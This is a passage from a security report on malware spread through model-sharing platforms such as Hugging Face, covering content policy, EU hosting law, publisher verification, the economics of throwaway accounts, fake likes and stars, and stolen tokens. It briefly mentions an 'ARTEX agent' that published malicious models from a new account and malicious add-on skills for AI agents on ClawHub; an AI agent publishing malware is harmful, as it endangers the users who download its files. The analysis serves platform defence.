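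The question of checks before publication has also come up for Spaces, though over deepfakes rather than malware. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what review it applied before an image-editing Space became public. She cited an investigation of nearly 500 Spaces in which only 3% showed signs of moderating the images they produced. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Checking what a hosted app does for each visitor is harder than scanning a file, so Hugging Face might still be able to scan model files before publishing them.

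### Reports, removal and appeals

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content designed to damage devices or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code". It also bans cryptocurrency mining and offering people rewards for likes. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October 2026.

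The ban covers much more than a scanner does. It applies to every kind of attack in the incident reports, including lure pages, because it does not depend on where the payload is or which file format the attacker uses. Hugging Face can therefore remove a repository that breaks the policy even if every file in it has a clean badge, but someone has to notice the repository first.

Hugging Face users can report a repository from a menu on its page by choosing a reason and writing an explanation. The available reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other", so there is no separate category for malware. The report opens a public discussion, which alerts other visitors but also the attacker, who may delete evidence or move to another account. Reports about individual comments go to Hugging Face's moderation team instead.

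Under the Hugging Face policy text quoted by ConductAtlas, malicious code is "subject to immediate action", though the quoted passage sets no specific deadline. Hugging Face's terms allow it to disable or remove the content, and to suspend or close the publisher's account, without giving notice or a cause.

Under its terms, Hugging Face tries to delete a closed account's repositories within 90 days, but it does not delete what the user contributed to other people's repositories. This is sensible when an ordinary user leaves, since other people's projects may depend on those contributions. After an attack, however, Hugging Face or the owners of those repositories would have to look for harmful contributions separately.

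Under Hugging Face's terms, users also download other people's content at their own risk. The company generally limits its liability to $50 for a free service, except in cases of fraud, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Under these terms, someone who loses money to a malicious model would therefore have little chance of recovering it from the platform.

A publisher who disagrees with a removal can complain to Hugging Face's legal team. The complaint process matters because scanners raise many false alarms. If the complaint fails, a user in the EU can take the dispute to a certified independent body. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026).

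This right comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for hosting services, the companies that store material for their users. Under Article 6, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it has to act quickly once it knows. Hosting companies call this "notice and take down". The German company Hetzner, for example, informs the customer when it receives a report of illegal content or learns of it another way.

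The Act does not oblige a platform to inspect every model before publishing it, because Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users store. The platform can therefore decide how much to scan. Once it receives a credible report of malware, such as one from a researcher, it knows about the content and may become liable if it leaves the content online.

Online platforms also have to provide a free way to complain about their decisions. An unofficial summary of the Act, *content moderation*, lists removals, account suspensions and rejected reports among the decisions people can challenge. A researcher whose report of a malicious model is rejected could therefore complain. The summary does not list warning labels, so a publisher whose harmless model is labeled "unsafe" may have a weaker right to complain than one whose model the platform has removed, even if the label drives away most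 of the model's users.

### What the checks on publishers prove

Hugging Face offers several features that help confirm which person or organisation published a file. They make impersonation harder, but none proves that a file is harmless.

| Feature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The person logging in has a second credential as well as the password | Whether someone else is using a stolen access token |
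| Signed commit | Someone with the publisher's signing key made the change | Whether the signer is honest and still controls the key |
| Trusted publishing | A particular automated job sent the files | Whether someone has tampered with the code that the job uses |
| Verified organisation | The organisation controls a web domain | Whether its members' accounts are secure |
| Gated access | The downloader has an account and agreed to the author's conditions | Whether the publisher is honest |

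Two-factor login requires a one-time code from an app, usually on the user's phone, as well as a password. Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* explains that this protects the account even if a thief has the password. The feature is optional for individuals, but organisations on paid plans can require it for all their members. This is worthwhile because one careless member with permission to upload could put the whole organisation's models at risk.

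Two-factor login would probably not stop a thief who had stolen an access token with permission to upload, because a program that uploads with a token does not enter a one-time code. Ordinary tokens remain valid until the owner revokes them, so anyone who has run a malicious model should revoke every token on that computer and change their passwords.

Git accepts any author name on a commit. Signed commits address this weakness, which the attacker behind the npm package js-logger-pack apparently exploited. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of someone publishing a change under Elon Musk's name.

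A publisher signs a commit with a private key, a secret file that stays on the publisher's computer. Hugging Face checks the signature with the matching public key, which the publisher has added to the account. The email address on the key must also match the account's verified address. If both checks pass, the commit gets a "Verified" badge. An "Unverified" badge means the commit has a signature that Hugging Face could not confirm. A commit with no badge is unsigned.

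Hugging Face states that a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that the file is safe. It also says that people who know and trust the signer can fairly safely trust the file. This is reasonable if the signer's key and account are secure. Someone who took over the account could probably add a new key, so users who depend on signatures should also check that the key has not changed unexpectedly. A valid signature from an unknown publisher proves only that the publisher signed the file.

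On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing for teams that publish models automatically. Many teams keep their code on a site such as GitHub and use a build service that runs a set of instructions whenever the code changes. Before trusted publishing, the build service needed a stored Hugging Face token to upload the result, and anyone who stole that token could use it until the owner revoked it.

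With trusted publishing, the team stores no token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the team first tells Hugging Face which outside repository may publish the model, and preferably also which branch (line of development) and which set of instructions. When the publishing job runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that identifies the job. Hugging Face checks the signature and confirms that the statement exactly matches the team's settings. It then issues a token that lasts one hour and can change only one repository.

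This greatly reduces the damage that a leaked token can do. Hugging Face also labels the upload as automated and records which job it came from. PyPI and npm offer the same kind of publishing. In guidance for package libraries, Larson recommends combining it with build provenance, a signed record of how a file was made. But if an attacker changes the code in the approved repository, the job will pass every check and publish the attacker's version, so the team has to protect that outside repository as carefully as its Hugging Face account.

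In the same week, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for large organisations. These belong to the organisation rather than an employee, so automated work can continue when someone leaves. The account name on an upload may therefore identify the organisation but not the person responsible, so an organisation that uses these accounts needs its own record of who can start each job.

The verified badge comes closest to proving an organisation's identity. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists it among the features of paid plans, so cost may be one reason so few organisations have one. A small university group without a badge is not necessarily suspicious. Even when an organisation has a badge, users still need to know which domain it controls, because anyone can buy an unused domain, including one that resembles a famous company's.

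## Do accounts keep malware out? Theory and the record

The heaviest penalty most platforms can impose on a malicious publisher is to close the account. That would hurt a developer who has spent years building a reputation, but an attacker whose account is a day old can open another. Economists and computer scientists worked out the consequences of identities that are easy to replace long before people shared AI models, and the attacks of 2026 are a rough test of their conclusions.

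### Free names and distrust of newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities whose members can change names freely. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in a support group. When the members discovered the lie and drove her away, she told new stories in other groups.

Their model is a game with many players, paired at random in each round. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. All players can look up the past behaviour attached to a name. This is enough to keep players honest when names are permanent, because everyone can punish a known cheat in the next round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points, switch to a new name and pass for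 an honest newcomer.

The solution is to treat all newcomers badly. Established players sometimes cheat them, and newcomers have to accept this until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call it paying dues. Starting again now costs something, so a good name is worth more than the gain from cheating once. But honest newcomers pay the dues too. If a share α of the players leaves in each round and new players replace them, then

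average payoff per round = 1 − α / (2 − α)

With permanent names the average would be 1. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), it is about 0.947, roughly 5% less. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free.

Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people who traded game cards online expected anyone without a reputation to send their card first. A model-sharing platform could make new publishers wait, limit their uploads or keep their models off the trending list.

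Malware is a harder problem than cheating in the game, where a cheat gains one extra point and everyone sees it. A malicious model can infect many computers before anyone notices, and some victims may never trace a theft to it. Dues that keep card traders honest could be far too low to deter criminals.

Banning an account deters an attacker only if replacing it costs more than the attacker expects to earn from the replacement. A platform can therefore make accounts more expensive, or it can reduce what an attacker earns from each one by finding malware sooner and showing new uploads to fewer people.

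### One person posing as many

An attacker can also open many accounts in advance and run them together. Douceur named this trick in *The Sybil Attack* and proved that a network of computers with nobody in charge cannot prevent it, except under conditions that no large network would meet.

One possible defence is to require work from every participant, such as solving a puzzle that takes a computer some time. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still pass as 50 participants. If participants don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of false identities. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because once there are enough false members, they can vouch for any number of others.

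Hugging Face has central control over its accounts, but this gives limited protection because the company can be sure only that two accounts are different, not that two different people own them. Confirming an email address leaves that check to the email provider, and free providers let people open new addresses easily. Douceur warns that systems often depend on an outside authority in this way, and that a change in how the authority works can undermine their security.

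### Earnings and the price of an account

The fake Qwen2 models of September and October 2026 are the best case for testing the condition, because Pluto Security estimated what the attacker earned. According to Antipov, the attacker published the 31 repositories through seven Hugging Face accounts. The main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly $714 per account.

Hugging Face does not list a phone number among the details it requires, so a new account may cost an attacker nothing but a few minutes. Even a phone check would add little. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive the confirmation codes that websites send by text message and sell them to people who want false accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025:

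| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Verifications that $714 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 145 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 220 |
| United States | $0.26 | 2,700 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 7,100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 8,900 |

Some of these verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, a working account with a Japanese number would cost about $23, but the attacker's average earnings were still 30 times that.

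The $714 estimate may be too low because it covers only the main wallet, and because some versions of the malware gave the attacker remote access to servers, which could be worth more than the mining. It may be too high because ModelScope also removed accounts linked to the campaign, so the attacker had more than seven accounts. It also leaves out the cost of writing the malware and running the control servers.

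Average earnings per account may also be a poor guide to what one more account would earn. A single repository accounted for most of the campaign's downloads, so one account may have earned nearly all the money. The verification prices also come from social networks, shops and similar services, where fake accounts may be easier or harder to verify than on Hugging Face.

These weaknesses matter little because the two amounts being compared are very far apart. At the Japanese price, the attacker would have had to buy about 1,000 verifications to spend $5,000. The attacker's behaviour also fits the theory, since 19 more repositories appeared within days after Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts.

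Other attackers have come back just as quickly. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* describes Android malware whose repository disappeared in late December 2025. A replacement with a different name appeared almost immediately, and the security company Bitdefender found that it used the same underlying code.

### How attackers spread their uploads

The campaigns of 2026 used accounts in very different ways.

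| Campaign | Accounts | What they published | Uploads per account | What is known about the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Qwen2 models | 7 on Hugging Face | 31 repositories | 4 | ModelScope removed linked accounts too |
| Game cheats, GitHub | 1,557 | 1,559 repositories | 1 | About two weeks old |
| Game cheats, Hugging Face | 175 | 3,501 Spaces | 20 | Mostly created in 2025, some apparently hijacked |
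| Malicious ClawHub add-ons | 13 | 575 skills | 44 | Two accounts published 93% of the skills |
| Models made by the ARTEX agent | 1 | 13 repositories | 13 | New, and renamed the same day |
| Malicious GGUF models | 2 | 5 repositories | 2 or 3 | One name also appeared on Ollama |

The figures for ClawHub, the directory of add-ons for AI agents, come from the security company Acronis. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, one account published 334 of the malicious skills and another published 199. The other 11 accounts published 42 between them. Whoever published hundreds of malicious skills from one account evidently didn't expect to lose it soon.

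The strength of an upload limit depends on the price of accounts. If ClawHub had allowed each account ten skills, the two main publishers would have needed 54 accounts instead of two. A typical text-message verification costs around 50 cents, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, the project behind the Cambridge prices. At that price, the 52 extra accounts would have cost about $26. The limit would have made more work for the attackers and might have slowed them down, but it would not have made the campaign unprofitable.

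On GitHub, the people behind the game cheats used almost exactly one account for each repository. This is sensible when accounts are easy to get, because closing one removes only one lure page. On Hugging Face they put about 20 Spaces on each account, perhaps because older accounts were harder to replace.

### Waiting periods and older accounts

Some websites make new members wait before they can post, so that an attacker who loses an account can't return the same day. A one-week wait would not have stopped the game-cheat campaign. The Hacker News reports that the attackers registered the 1,557 GitHub accounts in mid-November, about two weeks before publishing the last wave of repositories.

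A one-month wait would have blocked those accounts on that date, but the attackers could have registered them in October instead. A wait barely hinders attackers who plan ahead and keep spare accounts. An honest newcomer who wants to share a model today would have to wait the full month.

A waiting period is more useful against someone who has no accounts in reserve. The ARTEX agent published its first malicious model from a fresh account, so even a one-day wait would have delayed it. A wait should also make false accounts a little more expensive. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, reports that false social media accounts start at about 8 cents and that older ones cost more.

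A waiting period for new accounts would have done little on Hugging Face, because the campaign used older accounts. JFrog believes some of them were hijacked. If so, a rule that trusts older accounts would have helped the attackers, who would have benefited from the real owners' history.

### Likes and stars for sale

Accounts that are easy to create also let attackers fake popularity. The false Privacy Filter had 667 likes when Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts behind them had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, while 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. The likes, along with a download count of about 244,000 that was almost certainly inflated too, helped the repository reach the top of the trending list in under 18 hours.

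Likes can cost even less than accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a study of social networks in which €10 bought 10,000 likes. At that rate, 667 likes would cost about €0.67. Likes on Hugging Face may be more expensive because fewer people sell them, but the price would have to be hundreds of times higher before it mattered to a cryptocurrency thief.

The game-cheat attackers' accounts starred one another's repositories, so the attackers didn't need to get stars from a vendor. This is close to the problem Douceur described with vouching, where an attacker who controls enough accounts can have them recommend one another without limit.

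*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of fake stars, searched records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. The team looked for accounts that starred one repository and then did nothing else, and for groups of dozens of accounts that starred the same repositories within the same 30 days. They then kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than half of one month's stars, which left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

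Most of these repositories were meant to be short-lived, and about 84% were active for less than ten days. Judging by their names, many of those that had since disappeared offered pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. The team could not inspect the deleted files, but inferred from the names and from similar repositories still online that most of them probably contained malware.

By January 2025, 90% of the repositories were gone, but only 57% of the accounts the team checked were. Among randomly chosen repositories and accounts, the figures were 5% and 4%. He and colleagues suggest that GitHub may prioritize removing malware, or that their method may have mistaken some real users for fake ones. Any fake accounts that remain can promote more repositories. The team also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, which suggests that GitHub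 sometimes removes fake accounts without checking what they had promoted.

Fake stars have a limited effect on how many real stars a repository gains. In the team's statistical model, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months the effect turned slightly negative. This should discourage an honest company that wants lasting attention, but it should do little to deter an attacker whose repository will be gone in ten days.

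A platform can weaken this method without making accounts harder to get. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page, which covered five programming languages. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking filters out most false popularity. They recommend giving more weight to stars from established users and ignoring those from suspicious accounts. On Hugging Face, such a rule might have kept the false Privacy Filter off the trending list, where most of its real victims probably found it.

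### How accounts help investigators

When an attacker reuses an account, investigators can link the uploads. JFrog could connect all 13 of the ARTEX agent's repositories, nine of them malformed test uploads, because they belonged to one publisher. The account's name changed during the day, but its internal ID did not, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face could therefore remove the repositories together. Without accounts, investigators would have had to find and connect them one by one.

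For this reason, renaming an account does little to disguise it, although the new name may fool a visitor who sees nothing else. Friedman and Resnick describe how eBay let members change their names but kept their feedback attached. A model-sharing platform could likewise show a publisher's recent names. The publisher could still open a new account, just as an eBay member with bad feedback could register again with a new email address.

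Even fake accounts can help expose an attacker. Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed the publisher of the six earlier repositories that HiddenLayer found. The attacker had bought or created these accounts to make the model look trustworthy, and reusing them helped researchers connect the two publishers.

Names can also link accounts on different platforms. ThreatRoundup lists a copy of one malicious GGUF model on Ollama under the name its publisher used on Hugging Face. Satou traced the distribution of the js-logger-pack malware to a group of connected public profiles. Investigators have to be careful with such clues, because that attacker had also planted a false name.

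Removing linked accounts together makes an attack more expensive, because the attacker loses them all at once. GitHub did this with an earlier wave of game-cheat repositories, but the attackers soon returned, so the loss evidently did not deter them. The removal still shortened the time those pages could mislead visitors.

### What PyPI and npm have tried

Python and JavaScript package registries have dealt with accounts that are easy to create for longer than model-sharing platforms have. PyPI, the Python registry, has several times stopped accepting new users when malicious packages arrived faster than its staff could handle them. One pause, in March 2024, lasted about ten hours.

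Pausing registration gives staff time to clean up and immediately hinders an attacker who relies on new accounts. It also shuts out every honest newcomer, and an attacker with spare accounts can carry on. A fall in malicious uploads during a pause is weak evidence of deterrence, because the pause itself prevents attackers from opening new accounts. A better measure would be the number of malicious packages published in the weeks after registration reopens.

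PyPI has required two-factor login from all its users since the start of 2024, and npm requires it for publishers of its most widely used packages. This protects existing accounts but doesn't stop attackers from creating new ones, since they can set up a second factor in a minute or two.

Attackers can also get past two-factor login. In September 2025, an attacker posing as npm emailed the maintainer of several very popular packages and persuaded him to enter his password and one-time code on an imitation website. The attacker then used them to publish malicious versions of the packages. Physical security keys prevent this trick because they work only on the real site. Model-sharing platforms could reasonably require them for the publishers of their most downloaded models, who are few and whose accounts are the most valuable to steal.

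### Making accounts more expensive

If accounts are too easy to get, a platform could charge for them. Friedman and Resnick show why this works badly when some people have much more money than others. In their example, players stay for ten rounds and earn about 10 points by cooperating. The same amount of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. Cheating once brings 1 extra point, so to deter a rich player, the fee must reduce that player's satisfaction by at least 1 point. Even the minimum fee would then reduce a poor player's satisfaction by 100 points, ten times what that player could gain by joining, so a fee low enough for poor players would not deter rich ones.

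Hugging Face would have the same problem. A fee of about $700 per account might have made the false Qwen2 campaign unprofitable, but a gang that expected to steal more than that would still pay it, and hardly any student or volunteer would pay it to give away a model.

A bond would be fairer, because publishers would lose their deposit only if the platform found malware. Friedman and Resnick note that this requires a central authority to judge who has broken the rules, which they considered a drawback on the early internet. Hugging Face already makes such judgements. But honest publishers would still have to put up the money, and some would lose it to scanner errors unless a person checked each case.

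Checking identity documents is another way to raise the price. Verifications in Japan cost about 19 times as much as in the United States, and the Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. An attacker can avoid these rules by buying a number from a cheaper country, unless the platform refuses numbers from there. Few platforms would want to refuse numbers from every cheap country, because these include the United States and the United Kingdom.

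A platform could examine identity documents itself, which would be harder to evade, but it would then hold copies of many people's passports. Publishers would have good reason to worry about that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. People without suitable documents could not publish, and others might decide that sharing a model was not worth the trouble.

Some people also have good reasons to hide their names. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. Someone who publishes a model trained on a censored language or on testimony about torture may well need anonymity too. A real-name rule would probably deter some of these publishers more than it would deter criminals, who can use stolen documents.

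### One account per person, without a name

People can be anonymous and still be accountable. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the trouble usually comes from identities people can throw away rather than anonymous ones. A person who can have only one account has a strong reason to protect it, even if nobody knows who owns it.

Friedman and Resnick use an analogy to explain how to issue such accounts. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. An official checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the official's signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant can now prove that her pseudonym is genuine, and the official knows that she has one but not what it is. Encryption can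 do the same electronically.

The scheme still needs a reliable way to tell people apart at the start. Ford and Strauss propose gatherings where each person who attends receives one pseudonym. This avoids identity documents, but attending would be a lot to ask of someone who wants to upload one small model, particularly if they live far from any gathering.

Permanent identities also make wrongful bans more serious, because a banned publisher could not return under a new identity. The appeals process would therefore have to be very good. People who don't plan to publish could also sell their single identity to someone who does. The price would probably be well above 50 cents, but nobody knows whether it would be above $714.

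Less ambitiously, platforms could ask more of publishers as their audience grows. A newcomer could publish at once with an email address, but the model would stay off the trending list until the publisher passed a stronger check or a person reviewed the files. This resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game. It would have little effect on most hobbyists, since few of their models would trend anyway, and an attacker could expect to gain less from a new account. It would not help against someone who sends victims directly to a repository by email or through another website.

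### Stealing a trusted account

Established accounts become more valuable to thieves as it gets harder for new accounts to gain an audience. A stolen account comes with its age, its followers and perhaps a verified badge, so the attacker doesn't have to build a reputation. Many infostealers collect the passwords and login cookies needed to take over accounts, so one successful attack can provide the accounts for the next.

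Publishers also give away access by accident. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts that in December 2023, the company Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts, some belonging to organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A criminal who found a token with upload permission could have published files under a trusted organisation's name, and checks on new members would not have prevented it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now includes a page on secrets scanning, which searches repositories for passwords and tokens published by mistake.

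Trusted automated accounts carry the same risk. Researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot that converts models to safetensors. They could then propose changes to other people's models in the bot's name, and publishers used to accepting its suggestions might not have checked them closely.

Stricter checks on new publishers should come with better protection for existing accounts. Otherwise, attackers may steal accounts instead of opening new ones. That could leave users worse off, because they have less reason to be suspicious of a malicious file from a famous company's real account than of one from an unknown publisher.

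### Requiring downloaders to log in

The arguments for publisher accounts do not apply to people who only download models, because a login does not change the file they receive.

A login requirement would mainly hinder attackers who use the platform as storage. Cyber Security News describes malware that targeted Vietnamese financial organisations in January and fetched its payload from a Hugging Face dataset. If downloads had required a login, Hugging Face could have stopped them by closing one account. But the attacker could have bought another account or moved the file to a different website, so closing it would probably only have delayed the attack.

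But millions of people would need accounts and tokens that they don't need now, which would give malware more tokens to steal. The platform would also have a record of every model each person downloaded, which some users would find intrusive. Automated systems that fetch public models would stop working until someone gave them a token.

Requiring accounts would make download counts more reliable. If Hugging Face counted each account once, a publisher could no longer inflate the number by having a program request the same file repeatedly. At 8 cents an account, 244,000 false downloads would cost nearly $20,000. An attacker would need fewer than that to reach the top of the list, because honest models would also lose their repeated and anonymous downloads. Hugging Face could get much the same benefit by ranking models on downloads from logged-in users while still letting others download without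 an account. It would still need a way to recognise false accounts, since all 667 likes for the false Privacy Filter came from accounts.
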